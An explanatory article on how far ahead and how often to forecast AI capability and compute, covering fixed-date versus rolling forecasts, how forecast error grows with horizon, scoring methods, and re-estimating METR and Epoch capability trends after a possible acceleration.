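# Forecast horizons and update frequency for AI capability and compute projections

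## Fixed-date and rolling forecasts

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, how much computing power developers will use to build them, or when AI will reach a given level of ability. Governments, research funders and AI companies use these estimates to decide where to direct money, staff and regulation. Forecasters draw on surveys of researchers, platforms that pool many people's predictions, models of computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. With any of these methods, they must decide how far ahead to look and how often to update the estimate.

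Suppose a funder can pay for either a four-year programme to build tools that prove software safe or a six-month project to test whether current AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The programme will have been of little value if, by the time it ends, ordinary commercial models can do what the tools were meant to do, so the funder needs to estimate what AI systems will be able to do on one date four years away. For the testing project, the funder needs to estimate whether the test tasks will still be hard enough for the models that developers release in the next six months. A funder who keeps commissioning such tests will need a new estimate every six months, for the six months ahead.

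Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, put £59m behind a programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. In June 2025 it offered one organisation £18m for machine-learning work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals required applicants to predict how their own metrics would change over those two years, allowing for the general improvement of AI. By late November ARIA had dropped the grant. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities the grant was meant to pay for would soon arrive by default. ARIA later cancelled a second planned call as well because progress had "exceeded our original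 projections", according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. This is ARIA's own account, and the change of plan may have had other causes. The decision to drop the grant also came some time after Dalrymple had revised his forecast. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, but the selection continued until a colleague suggested stopping it.

On the short side, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for better tests of AI capability until April 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* describes such tests as closer to snapshots of present performance than guides to future development, and requires new tests to be hard enough to resist saturation, the point at which models score so well that a test no longer separates them. Even on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, frontier models scored under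 2% when it was released, but OpenAI was reporting 25% for its model o3 by the time of the call. Six months is also a realistic length for a grant, since Coefficient Giving expected typical projects in a call on AI for forecasting and reasoning to last between six months and two years.

### What forecasters predict

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. It is a comparatively observable input. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, calls input measures crude because the same amount of compute does not always yield the same capability and developers often keep the figures private.

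The task time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of them at the evaluation nonprofit METR, timed skilled people on most of 170 software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

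The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They modelled the score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and fitted this to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and the public index rescales the paper's units.

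Milestone forecasts estimate when something will happen rather than how much of it there will be. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and forecast dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. On Metaculus, a platform that pools forecasts from the public, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

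"Horizon" has two meanings in this literature, and both can appear in a single result. A forecast horizon is the calendar time from the day of forecasting to the predicted date, while a task time horizon is the length of a task. Ho and colleagues used a forecast horizon of three years, extrapolating their scale to October 2028, and converted the answer into a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

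### The two types of forecast

A fixed-date forecast is a prediction of conditions on a specific date, or of when a specific milestone will be reached. Revisions keep the same target, so if the target is a date, the forecast horizon shrinks with each revision. A rolling forecast keeps the same horizon, so each update moves the target date forward.

Econometricians call fixed-date forecasts "fixed-event" and rolling forecasts "fixed-horizon". Yetman (2018), in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, uses inflation as an example. Forecasts of inflation in 2017, made in consecutive months, are fixed-event, while forecasts of inflation over the coming twelve months, made at different times, are fixed-horizon. The terminology can differ in older work. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, used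 "Fixed Horizon" for a series of forecasts of the same event, which Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, and later authors call fixed-event.

Converting one type into the other costs accuracy. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, panellists give probabilities each quarter for growth and inflation in the current and the next calendar year. Policymakers often want to know the uncertainty a constant number of quarters ahead, as Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, point out. The common repair is a weighted average. With k months of the year left, counting the current one, the twelve-month forecast is approximately

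(k/12) × this year's forecast + ((12 − k)/12) × next year's forecast,

which in October means weights of 3/12 and 9/12. Yetman compared this approximation with true twelve-month forecasts from the same panellists and found an average gap of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the level of inflation. Anyone who reads a twelve-month AI forecast off two year-end forecasts takes on an error of the same kind.

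The same trend can be used to forecast a quantity's value on a named date or the date it will reach a milestone. If a quantity now stands at x and doubles every d months, its value after h months is x · 2^(h/d), and it reaches a threshold M after d · log₂(M/x) months. For example, one working month (167 hours) is about 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. At a doubling time of roughly seven months, reaching that threshold would take a little under four years from o3's release in April 2025, so until around the start of 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for the same threshold. With a doubling time of five months, the date would come about 13 months sooner.

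### How far ahead, and how often

Forecasters can choose how far ahead to predict separately from how often to update, although debate about AI forecasts tends to treat long-range prediction and frequent updating as alternatives. All four combinations of long or short range with frequent or infrequent updates exist or easily could.

| | Made once, or seldom renewed | Renewed at short intervals |
|---|---|---|
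| **Target several years away** | The capability score for October 2028 that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 | The Metaculus median date for AGI, which moves whenever forecasters change their entries |
| **Target about two years away or less** | The two-year predictions that ARIA required from applicants, due once with the application | A projection of the ECI six months ahead, which an analyst refits every quarter |

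A forecaster who renews a forecast also has to decide whether to keep the old target or push it forward. Metaculus forecasters keep the same milestone, while the analyst in the last cell moves the target date three months later each time. Either kind of forecast can have a short or long horizon. For example, a ministry could publish a rolling estimate for ten years ahead every January, and a fixed-date forecast could cover the best score on some benchmark this December.

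How far ahead to forecast and how often to update are separate choices, so a failure may count against one more than the other. ARIA's trouble is decent evidence against leaving a multi-year estimate unrevised while the models it concerns keep changing, but much weaker evidence against making a multi-year estimate at all.

### Scoring a forecast

For quantities that grow exponentially, such as task time horizon and training compute, it makes sense to measure forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome. If the true task time horizon turns out to be 8 hours, forecasts of 4 and 16 hours miss by 4 and 8 hours, but each is wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling. Multiplying the error in doublings by the doubling time in months gives the number of months by which the forecaster was early or late. For the ECI, a plain difference is enough because the score already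 behaves like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score, C, rises in a roughly straight line over time and relates to the task time horizon by exp(3.69C − 4.58), so a difference of 0.2 in their units corresponds to about a factor of two in task length. This conversion is approximate, since it comes from a fit with an R² of 0.85.

A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, but checking this takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues ten independent 80% intervals will have eight hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so six hits would be only weak evidence of poor calibration. Overlapping rolling forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because twelve monthly forecasts that each reach a year ahead share most of the same events.

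Ganics and colleagues apply a finer test to whole probability distributions. For each outcome, they take the probability that the forecast had assigned to values at or below it. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, outcomes are repeatedly higher than most of what the forecaster thought likely, the pattern Dalrymple described for AI models in 2025. Even a very vague forecast can be well calibrated, so calibration alone does not reward precision. The logarithmic score rewards precision by taking the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

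The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If the true chance is q, the expected score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest at p = q, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe.

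None of this yields an error for a milestone that has not arrived. If someone in 2026 gives a median of 2033 for AGI, the absence of AGI in 2028 is compatible with that forecast, and also with a median of 2060. Only the early part of the distribution can be scored by then. For example, a forecaster who put 30% on arrival by 2028 can receive a Brier score on that claim at the end of 2028. The 37-year shift on Metaculus measures how far opinion moved, not forecast error, and the true date may lie on either side of both medians. Sarma and colleagues accordingly list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. A partial remedy is to score the trend from which the milestone date is projected. The projection to month-long tasks implies a task time horizon for each year on the way, and those values can be checked much sooner, although a good fit in 2027 would not guarantee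 the date in 2029.

### The case for each practice

One argument for a distant fixed date is that it leaves time to prepare. Training specialists, building secure facilities and passing laws take years, and someone who looks only twelve months ahead will learn of the need too late to meet it. The forecast does not have to be precise to be useful for this. Sarma and colleagues compare it with defence planning, where planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on their probability. A fixed date also makes revisions easy to interpret. Yetman observes that when the outcome being forecast stays the same, a changed forecast must reflect changed expectations, whereas a new figure in a rolling series may differ only because its target date has moved.

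The case for short rolling forecasts is that they give forecasters early feedback and that error tends to grow with the forecast horizon. A forecaster who issues a twelve-month forecast every quarter has nine resolved forecasts after three years, though their periods overlap, and can correct a bad method while it still matters. A single forecast for 2035 cannot be checked this way until 2035. Sarma and colleagues add that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they want forecasters to track several indicators in real time. This supports updating forecasts often, whether their target dates are near or distant. They also caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events, so a good record on rolling forecasts does not necessarily carry over to the distant dates on which slow preparations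 depend.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how informative a forecast is several years ahead. An early estimate of a distant date is worth acting on, even before anyone can score it, if error grows slowly with the forecast horizon. If error grows quickly, the estimate is mainly useful for listing possibilities, and funding should go to forecasts that someone keeps updating.

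## How forecast error grows with distance

When a quantity improves at a roughly steady percentage rate, forecasters can calculate how fast their error should grow with the forecast horizon and check the result against past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did both for the unit costs of several dozen technologies, including transistors and beer. Their formula has two parts, one that matters most a year ahead and another that matters most decades ahead.

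### The error formula

Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year y changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

The shocks are independent of each other, with mean zero and standard deviation K. This makes the model a random walk with drift, in which an unusual year shifts every later value. Most earlier work had used a straight line with noise around it, so one unusual year did not affect the next.

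The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Call the estimate μ̂. In that average all the intermediate values cancel, so only the first and last points of the estimation window count. If y₀ is today's value, the forecast for t years ahead is y₀ + μ̂t, while the outcome will be y₀ + μt + (n₁ + … + n_t). Subtracting one from the other gives

error = (μ − μ̂)t + (n₁ + … + n_t).

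The first part depends only on past shocks and the second only on future ones, so they are independent and their variances add. A sum of t shocks has variance K²t. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by t multiplies the variance by t². The total is

error variance = K²(t + t²/m).

The term K²t comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly. The term K²t²/m comes from misjudging the slope. It is smaller than the shock term until t = m and larger after that. The typical error therefore grows roughly with the square root of distance at first and in proportion to distance later.

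### A worked example

The table shows forecast errors for a hypothetical quantity with yearly shocks of K = 0.5, when the forecaster has ten past changes to fit. Each error is one standard deviation, expressed as a factor, so 3.9 means an outcome 3.9 times higher or lower than the central forecast. About two in three outcomes should fall within that factor of the central forecast.

| Years ahead | Error if the slope were known | Error with an estimated slope | Share of variance due to the slope |
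|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 33% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 50% |
| 20 | 9.4 | 48 | 67% |

The errors at one, five and ten years are about 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 doublings. A 95% interval at ten years would run from one-eightieth of the central forecast to 80 times it. In practice the interval should be wider, because the forecaster also has to estimate K, and an estimate based on a calm decade will be too small. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. The mean squared error, in units of the estimated K, then rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This factor is 1.3 for ten past changes and 2 for five.

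Now suppose a forecaster predicts a value for a fixed date ten years away and updates the forecast every year. After five years, the forecaster has fifteen yearly changes to fit, and the typical error has fallen from a factor of 9.4 to a factor of 3.6. Starting from the latest value but keeping the original slope would have reduced it to 3.9, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the date being nearer rather than from re-estimating the slope.

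A rolling ten-year forecast does not have this advantage. After a decade of renewals, when the estimation window contains twenty yearly changes, its typical error is still a factor of 6.9. That error cannot fall below a factor of 4.9, which would remain even if the slope were known exactly.

The example also shows why accurate one-year forecasts are weak evidence that ten-year forecasts will be accurate. If the estimated slope is wrong by one standard error, K/√m, or about 0.16 a year, the one-year forecast shifts by 17%, which is hard to notice when an ordinary shock moves the outcome by a factor of 1.6. Over ten years, the same slope error shifts the forecast by a factor of 4.9. The forecaster would need about 40 one-year forecasts with that slope before the average miss reached twice its standard error.

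### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, most of them from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs fell at a statistically significant rate. For every year with five earlier yearly changes, they estimated the drift and the shock size, K, from those changes, then forecast each later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool a stable series such as American milk (K of 0.02 over the full series) with a volatile one such as DNA sequencing (0.83).

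The squared errors grew with distance much as t + t²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as the simple formula implied. Shocks that carry over from one year to the next can explain the gap. If a good year tends to follow a good year, shocks pile up instead of cancelling. Farmer and Lafond therefore replaced the independent shock n_t with v_t + θv_{t−1}, where v is a fresh shock with variance σ² and θ is the share that carries over. The error variance becomes

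σ²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(t + t²/m)],

with K² = (1 + θ²)σ². Setting θ to zero gives back the simple formula. A value of 0.63 matched the observed errors well over the whole 20 years. In the worked example, that value leaves the one-year error at a factor of 1.7 but raises the five-year error from 3.9 to 5.9 and the ten-year error from 9.4 to about 20.

The shape of the curve is better supported than this value of θ. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors, whereas estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. They say the series are too short to tell whether the model is correctly specified. Their selection of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. They used each full series to select the improving technologies, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This excluded nuclear power,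 whose costs rose.

Forecast errors shrank as the estimation window grew from 4 to 16 years, by about as much as expected if each technology's drift were constant. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, measured in logarithms. Solar modules improved by 0.10 a year with a K of 0.15, and memory chips by 0.45 with a K of 0.38.

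### Extrapolating on time or on production

Forecasters might do better by extrapolating from a variable closer to the cause of progress than time, such as cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this by comparing six proposed laws on 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data. They fitted each law to all the data before a given year and scored its forecasts for later years. In their generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

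Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though the gap widened somewhat at long range. The two laws give nearly the same forecasts because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate r, then cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −r/g, which is Wright's law. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is right. Their forecasts would differ if production sped up or stalled, but using Wright's law would then require a forecast of production as well. A sixth law, which combined time with production, fitted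 past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

All the remaining laws lost accuracy at a similar rate as forecasts reached further ahead. The square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. For household solar electricity, using data to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Forecasting ten years further ahead raised the expected error from a factor of two to a factor of about five. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between laws, so the choice of law matters much less than how predictable the technology is.

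### Long-range human judgement

There is much less evidence on how error grows with distance for the many forecasts about events that have no long cost series. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from it. Many were too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody defined "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a reader cannot tell a confident error from a cautious one. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, so a reader also cannot tell whether accurate forecasts reflect skill or easy questions. Few forecasters had reason to expect that anyone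 would check their forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts and ran into several of the same problems.

Muehlhauser also questioned the common claim that the accuracy of expert predictions falls to chance about five years out. The claim rests on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts, whose published "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Accuracy fell over that range, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

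The 25-year questions from Tetlock's project came due in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers that 13 forecasters gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 states or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The table compares their Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of a forecaster who always gave the true average frequency of the event. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

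| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status:** frequency of the event | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Forecasters' Brier score | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Baseline Brier score | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** frequency of the event | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Forecasters' Brier score | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Baseline Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Part of the rise in the scores comes from the questions getting harder, even for the baseline, rather than from worse judgement, because more of the events happen over a longer period. The forecasters' error on borders was about 36% lower than the baseline's at ten years and 12% lower at 25. On nuclear status, it was about 44% lower at ten years and 30% lower at 25. These percentages are rough because they come from rounded scores and a handful of events, but they suggest that the forecasters still had some skill at 25 years and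 that it declined faster on borders than on nuclear status.

Specialists outperformed other forecasters only on nuclear status. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that came true and 9% to those that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better, and Tetlock and colleagues estimate that error grew about 2.5 times as fast per year as it did on nuclear status.

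The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵) if the periods are independent. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this calculation implies. This matters when asking experts for a near-term probability of an AI capability and then for a long-term one.

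Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study is weak evidence. They chose questions about things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and the study covered what they call a placid period of history. Participants spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of ten percentage points, on which 65% of the answers were zero. The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. The nuclear specialists also scored better on the chance of nuclear war, which they thought less likely than the others did, but a war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed that result.

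### Applying this to AI

The available AI series are much shorter than most of the cost series. The task time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured run from 2019 to 2025, which gives seven annual values and six yearly changes. With a five-change estimation window, Farmer and Lafond's backtest would produce only one forecast, one year ahead. Even if the rate of progress is constant, error from the slope exceeds error from shocks in forecasts more than six years ahead.

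Measuring more often over the same period does not reduce the forecast error for a given date. Dividing six years into 24 quarters gives four times as many changes, but each quarterly shock has a quarter of the variance of an annual one. Quarterly data do help an analyst estimate the size of the shocks, and each new quarter provides a more recent starting point. But the precision of the slope estimate depends on how many years the series covers.

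The size of the shocks, K, is also uncertain for AI. The natural logarithm of a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 1.2 a year. At that rate, the relationship across the 53 technologies would give a K of about 0.9, but this extrapolates beyond the fastest-improving technology and applies a relationship for costs to a capability. Ho and colleagues' three-year forecast implies a much smaller K. Its 95% interval is 2.6 to 30 weeks, and a random walk would produce an interval that narrow only if K were about 0.36 or lower, even with the slope known exactly.

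AI progress may be steadier than progress in other fast-moving technologies. A series that tracks the best model so far can never fall, for example, which removes some of the noise. But the interval may also be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on how well a model fitted past data were too narrow, and AI forecasters have little other evidence on which to base theirs.

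Human judgement does not obviously solve this problem. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debate threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run risk from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Tetlock and colleagues eventually showed that specialists had the better judgement on nuclear proliferation, but the same comparison cannot yet be made for long-run AI risk because the outcomes are not known.

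All of these calculations assume a constant underlying rate of progress, which is the assumption most likely to fail for AI. Farmer and Lafond note that if the drift varies, squared errors can easily grow faster than the square of the distance. Suppose that in the worked example the drift also takes a random step of 0.1 each year. The one-year error hardly changes, but the ten-year error roughly doubles, from a factor of 9.4 to about 20. This doesn't account for the extra difficulty of estimating a drift that changes.

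Other technologies have also changed pace. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, a statistical test suggests that progress has been faster since 2010. Its central projection to 2040 therefore uses the growth in payload since that year, with 10-year and 30-year windows as alternatives. An AI forecaster who suspects a similar change can also drop the older data, but if only two years of data remain, error from the estimated slope exceeds error from shocks once the forecast extends more than two years ahead.

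## Re-estimating a trend when its rate changes

If AI capability starts to grow faster and a forecaster keeps using the old rate, the forecasts will be too low, and the error will grow with the forecast horizon. Forecasters usually correct this by re-estimating the trend. They pick a series, decide how many years of it to use, fit a trend, check whether the rate has changed and project from the latest value. If the newest models become too capable for the test behind the series to measure, forecasters also have to replace the test. Analysts who re-estimated the trend for AI found that progress had sped up in 2024, but the clearest estimates came more than a year later. By spring 2026, the best-known test had too few hard tasks to measure the best models.

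### Choosing a series

A series that covers only one developer can show an acceleration that the field as a whole did not have. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, which compares Anthropic's models with each other, Mythos made about six months of progress in two. But when outside analysts converted its score to Epoch's scale to compare it with models from OpenAI and Google, Mythos was on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so part of the jump may have been catching up. A forecaster who wants to know what the best available model will do needs a series that covers every leading developer.

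OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

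Errors in a series distort its growth rate only if their relative size changes over time. If Kwa and colleagues had overstated the human time for every task by half, every time horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would be the same. When they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench Verified probably set them too low for the easiest fixes, which would have shortened the time horizons of weaker, mostly earlier models and made growth look faster.

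### Choosing an estimation window

A long estimation window averages out more noise, but after a trend break it mixes the old rate into the estimate. A short window avoids this but contains few AI models. The random walk with drift shows how to balance these two problems.

Suppose the yearly drift rose by δ, b years ago, and the forecaster fits the last m years, including some from before the break. A share (m − b)/m of the yearly changes then comes from the slower period, so the estimated drift is too low by δ(m − b)/m on average. A forecast t years ahead multiplies that shortfall by t. Adding its square to the earlier error formula gives

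mean squared error = K²(t + t²/m) + δ²t²((m − b)/m)².

Both terms that depend on m contain t², so the best window is the same for every forecast horizon. It is

m = b / (1 − K²/(2bδ²))

as long as 2bδ² is larger than K². If it is not, the forecaster should use the whole series.

The best estimation window is always somewhat longer than the time since the break. *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows for regression models more generally that keeping some data from before a break can improve forecasts, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias.

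How much old data to keep depends on the size of the break. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's data, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, which makes δ about 1.2. If K is 0.5, the best window one year after such a break is 13 months, which excludes almost all the data from before the break. If growth instead rises from threefold to fourfold, the best window is the whole series one year after the break and still about eight years two years after it.

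In practice, the forecaster has to estimate b and δ from the same few data points. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest two alternatives. One is to hold back the latest observations, forecast them from windows of different lengths, and keep the window that predicts them most accurately. The other is to average the forecasts from several windows. The first method needs enough recent observations to hold some back, and AI series rarely have that many. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and said they had little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone.

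### METR's three doubling times

In January, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which gives new task time horizons based on a larger set of tasks, and fitted the trend over three windows. The last column of the table extends each trend from the 320-minute time horizon that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Task time horizon after three years |
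|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold | 1.5 working months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 330-fold | 11 working months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,300-fold | 14 working years |

Forecasts from the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of about five after one year and about 110 after three. A planner could allow for both one-year forecasts, but the three-year forecasts range from AI that can do a large software task to AI that can do a substantial part of a career's work.

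The usual confidence intervals do not cover this disagreement. For their original 207-day doubling time, Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which allows 24-fold to 97-fold growth over three years. They calculated the interval by resampling task families, tasks and runs, so it reflects chance in which tasks were chosen but not the effect of choosing a different window.

A forecaster with no good reason to prefer one window can average the three growth rates. This gives a doubling time of about four months and 440-fold growth over three years. Models released since 2024 are in all three fits, so the average is weighted towards the recent rate.

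Part of the speed-up in METR's January figures came from the new tasks. Switching from the original task set to the new one cut the doubling time from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024, although most of the models were the same. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. For models since 2024, the change of tasks alone raises projected three-year growth from about 1,100-fold to 5,300-fold.

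Estimates over long windows have been more stable. A later METR results file, which the writer Dror Poleg charts on his website, runs to April 2026 and gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

### Testing for a trend break

Ho and colleagues built a test for accelerations in their capability scores. They fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimate the breakpoint's date as part of the fit, and count an acceleration as detected if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulated data where all models suddenly began to improve twice as fast, the test detected the change within two to three months when noise was moderate. Noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

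The test also produces many false positives. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in five contained an acceleration and the test detected all of them, only about 40% of positive results would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

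On the real data, the test put the break in April 2024. The capability score rose by 0.352 a year before the break and by 0.689 a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the threshold, so the test did not detect an acceleration. Other evidence makes an acceleration more likely. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend in task time horizon (p = 0.006), and their estimates for 2024 also suggested faster growth. The two papers use different measures but many of the same models, so their findings are not fully independent.

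The exact date of the change is less certain than the change itself. The fit puts the break in April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues think these models explain most of the later acceleration. A fit that allows only one sharp break gives a single date even if progress sped up gradually.

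Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest from the start of September 2024, just before o1 appeared. They extrapolated the trend in the best models' scores and compared it with the following year's results. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though they had deliberately chosen a bad moment. This is encouraging for one-year forecasts, but it is only one test and is weak evidence about longer ones. A forecast that kept the slope from before the break would be 0.34 units too low after a year, equivalent to a factor of about 3.5 in task length. After three years, the factor would be about 42.

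The same problem affects their forecast of a 17-week task time horizon in October 2028, which used a slope of 0.55 fitted to data from before and after the break. The slope since April 2024 gives about 79 weeks, far above the top of their 95% interval.

A single strong model is much weaker evidence of a break in the trend than a run of them. Todd considered several explanations for Mythos's jump. It could be chance, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that brings forward later progress and cannot continue at the same rate. AI could also be learning general skills that will keep speeding up its progress on long tasks, or making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible, and proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above trend. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI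 in 2027* reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later found progress running about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

### When models outgrow the test

METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% time horizon to estimate it precisely, and it has had few long ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, notes that frontier models' time horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, a range in which the original task set had only 14 tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already called the new set nearly saturated.

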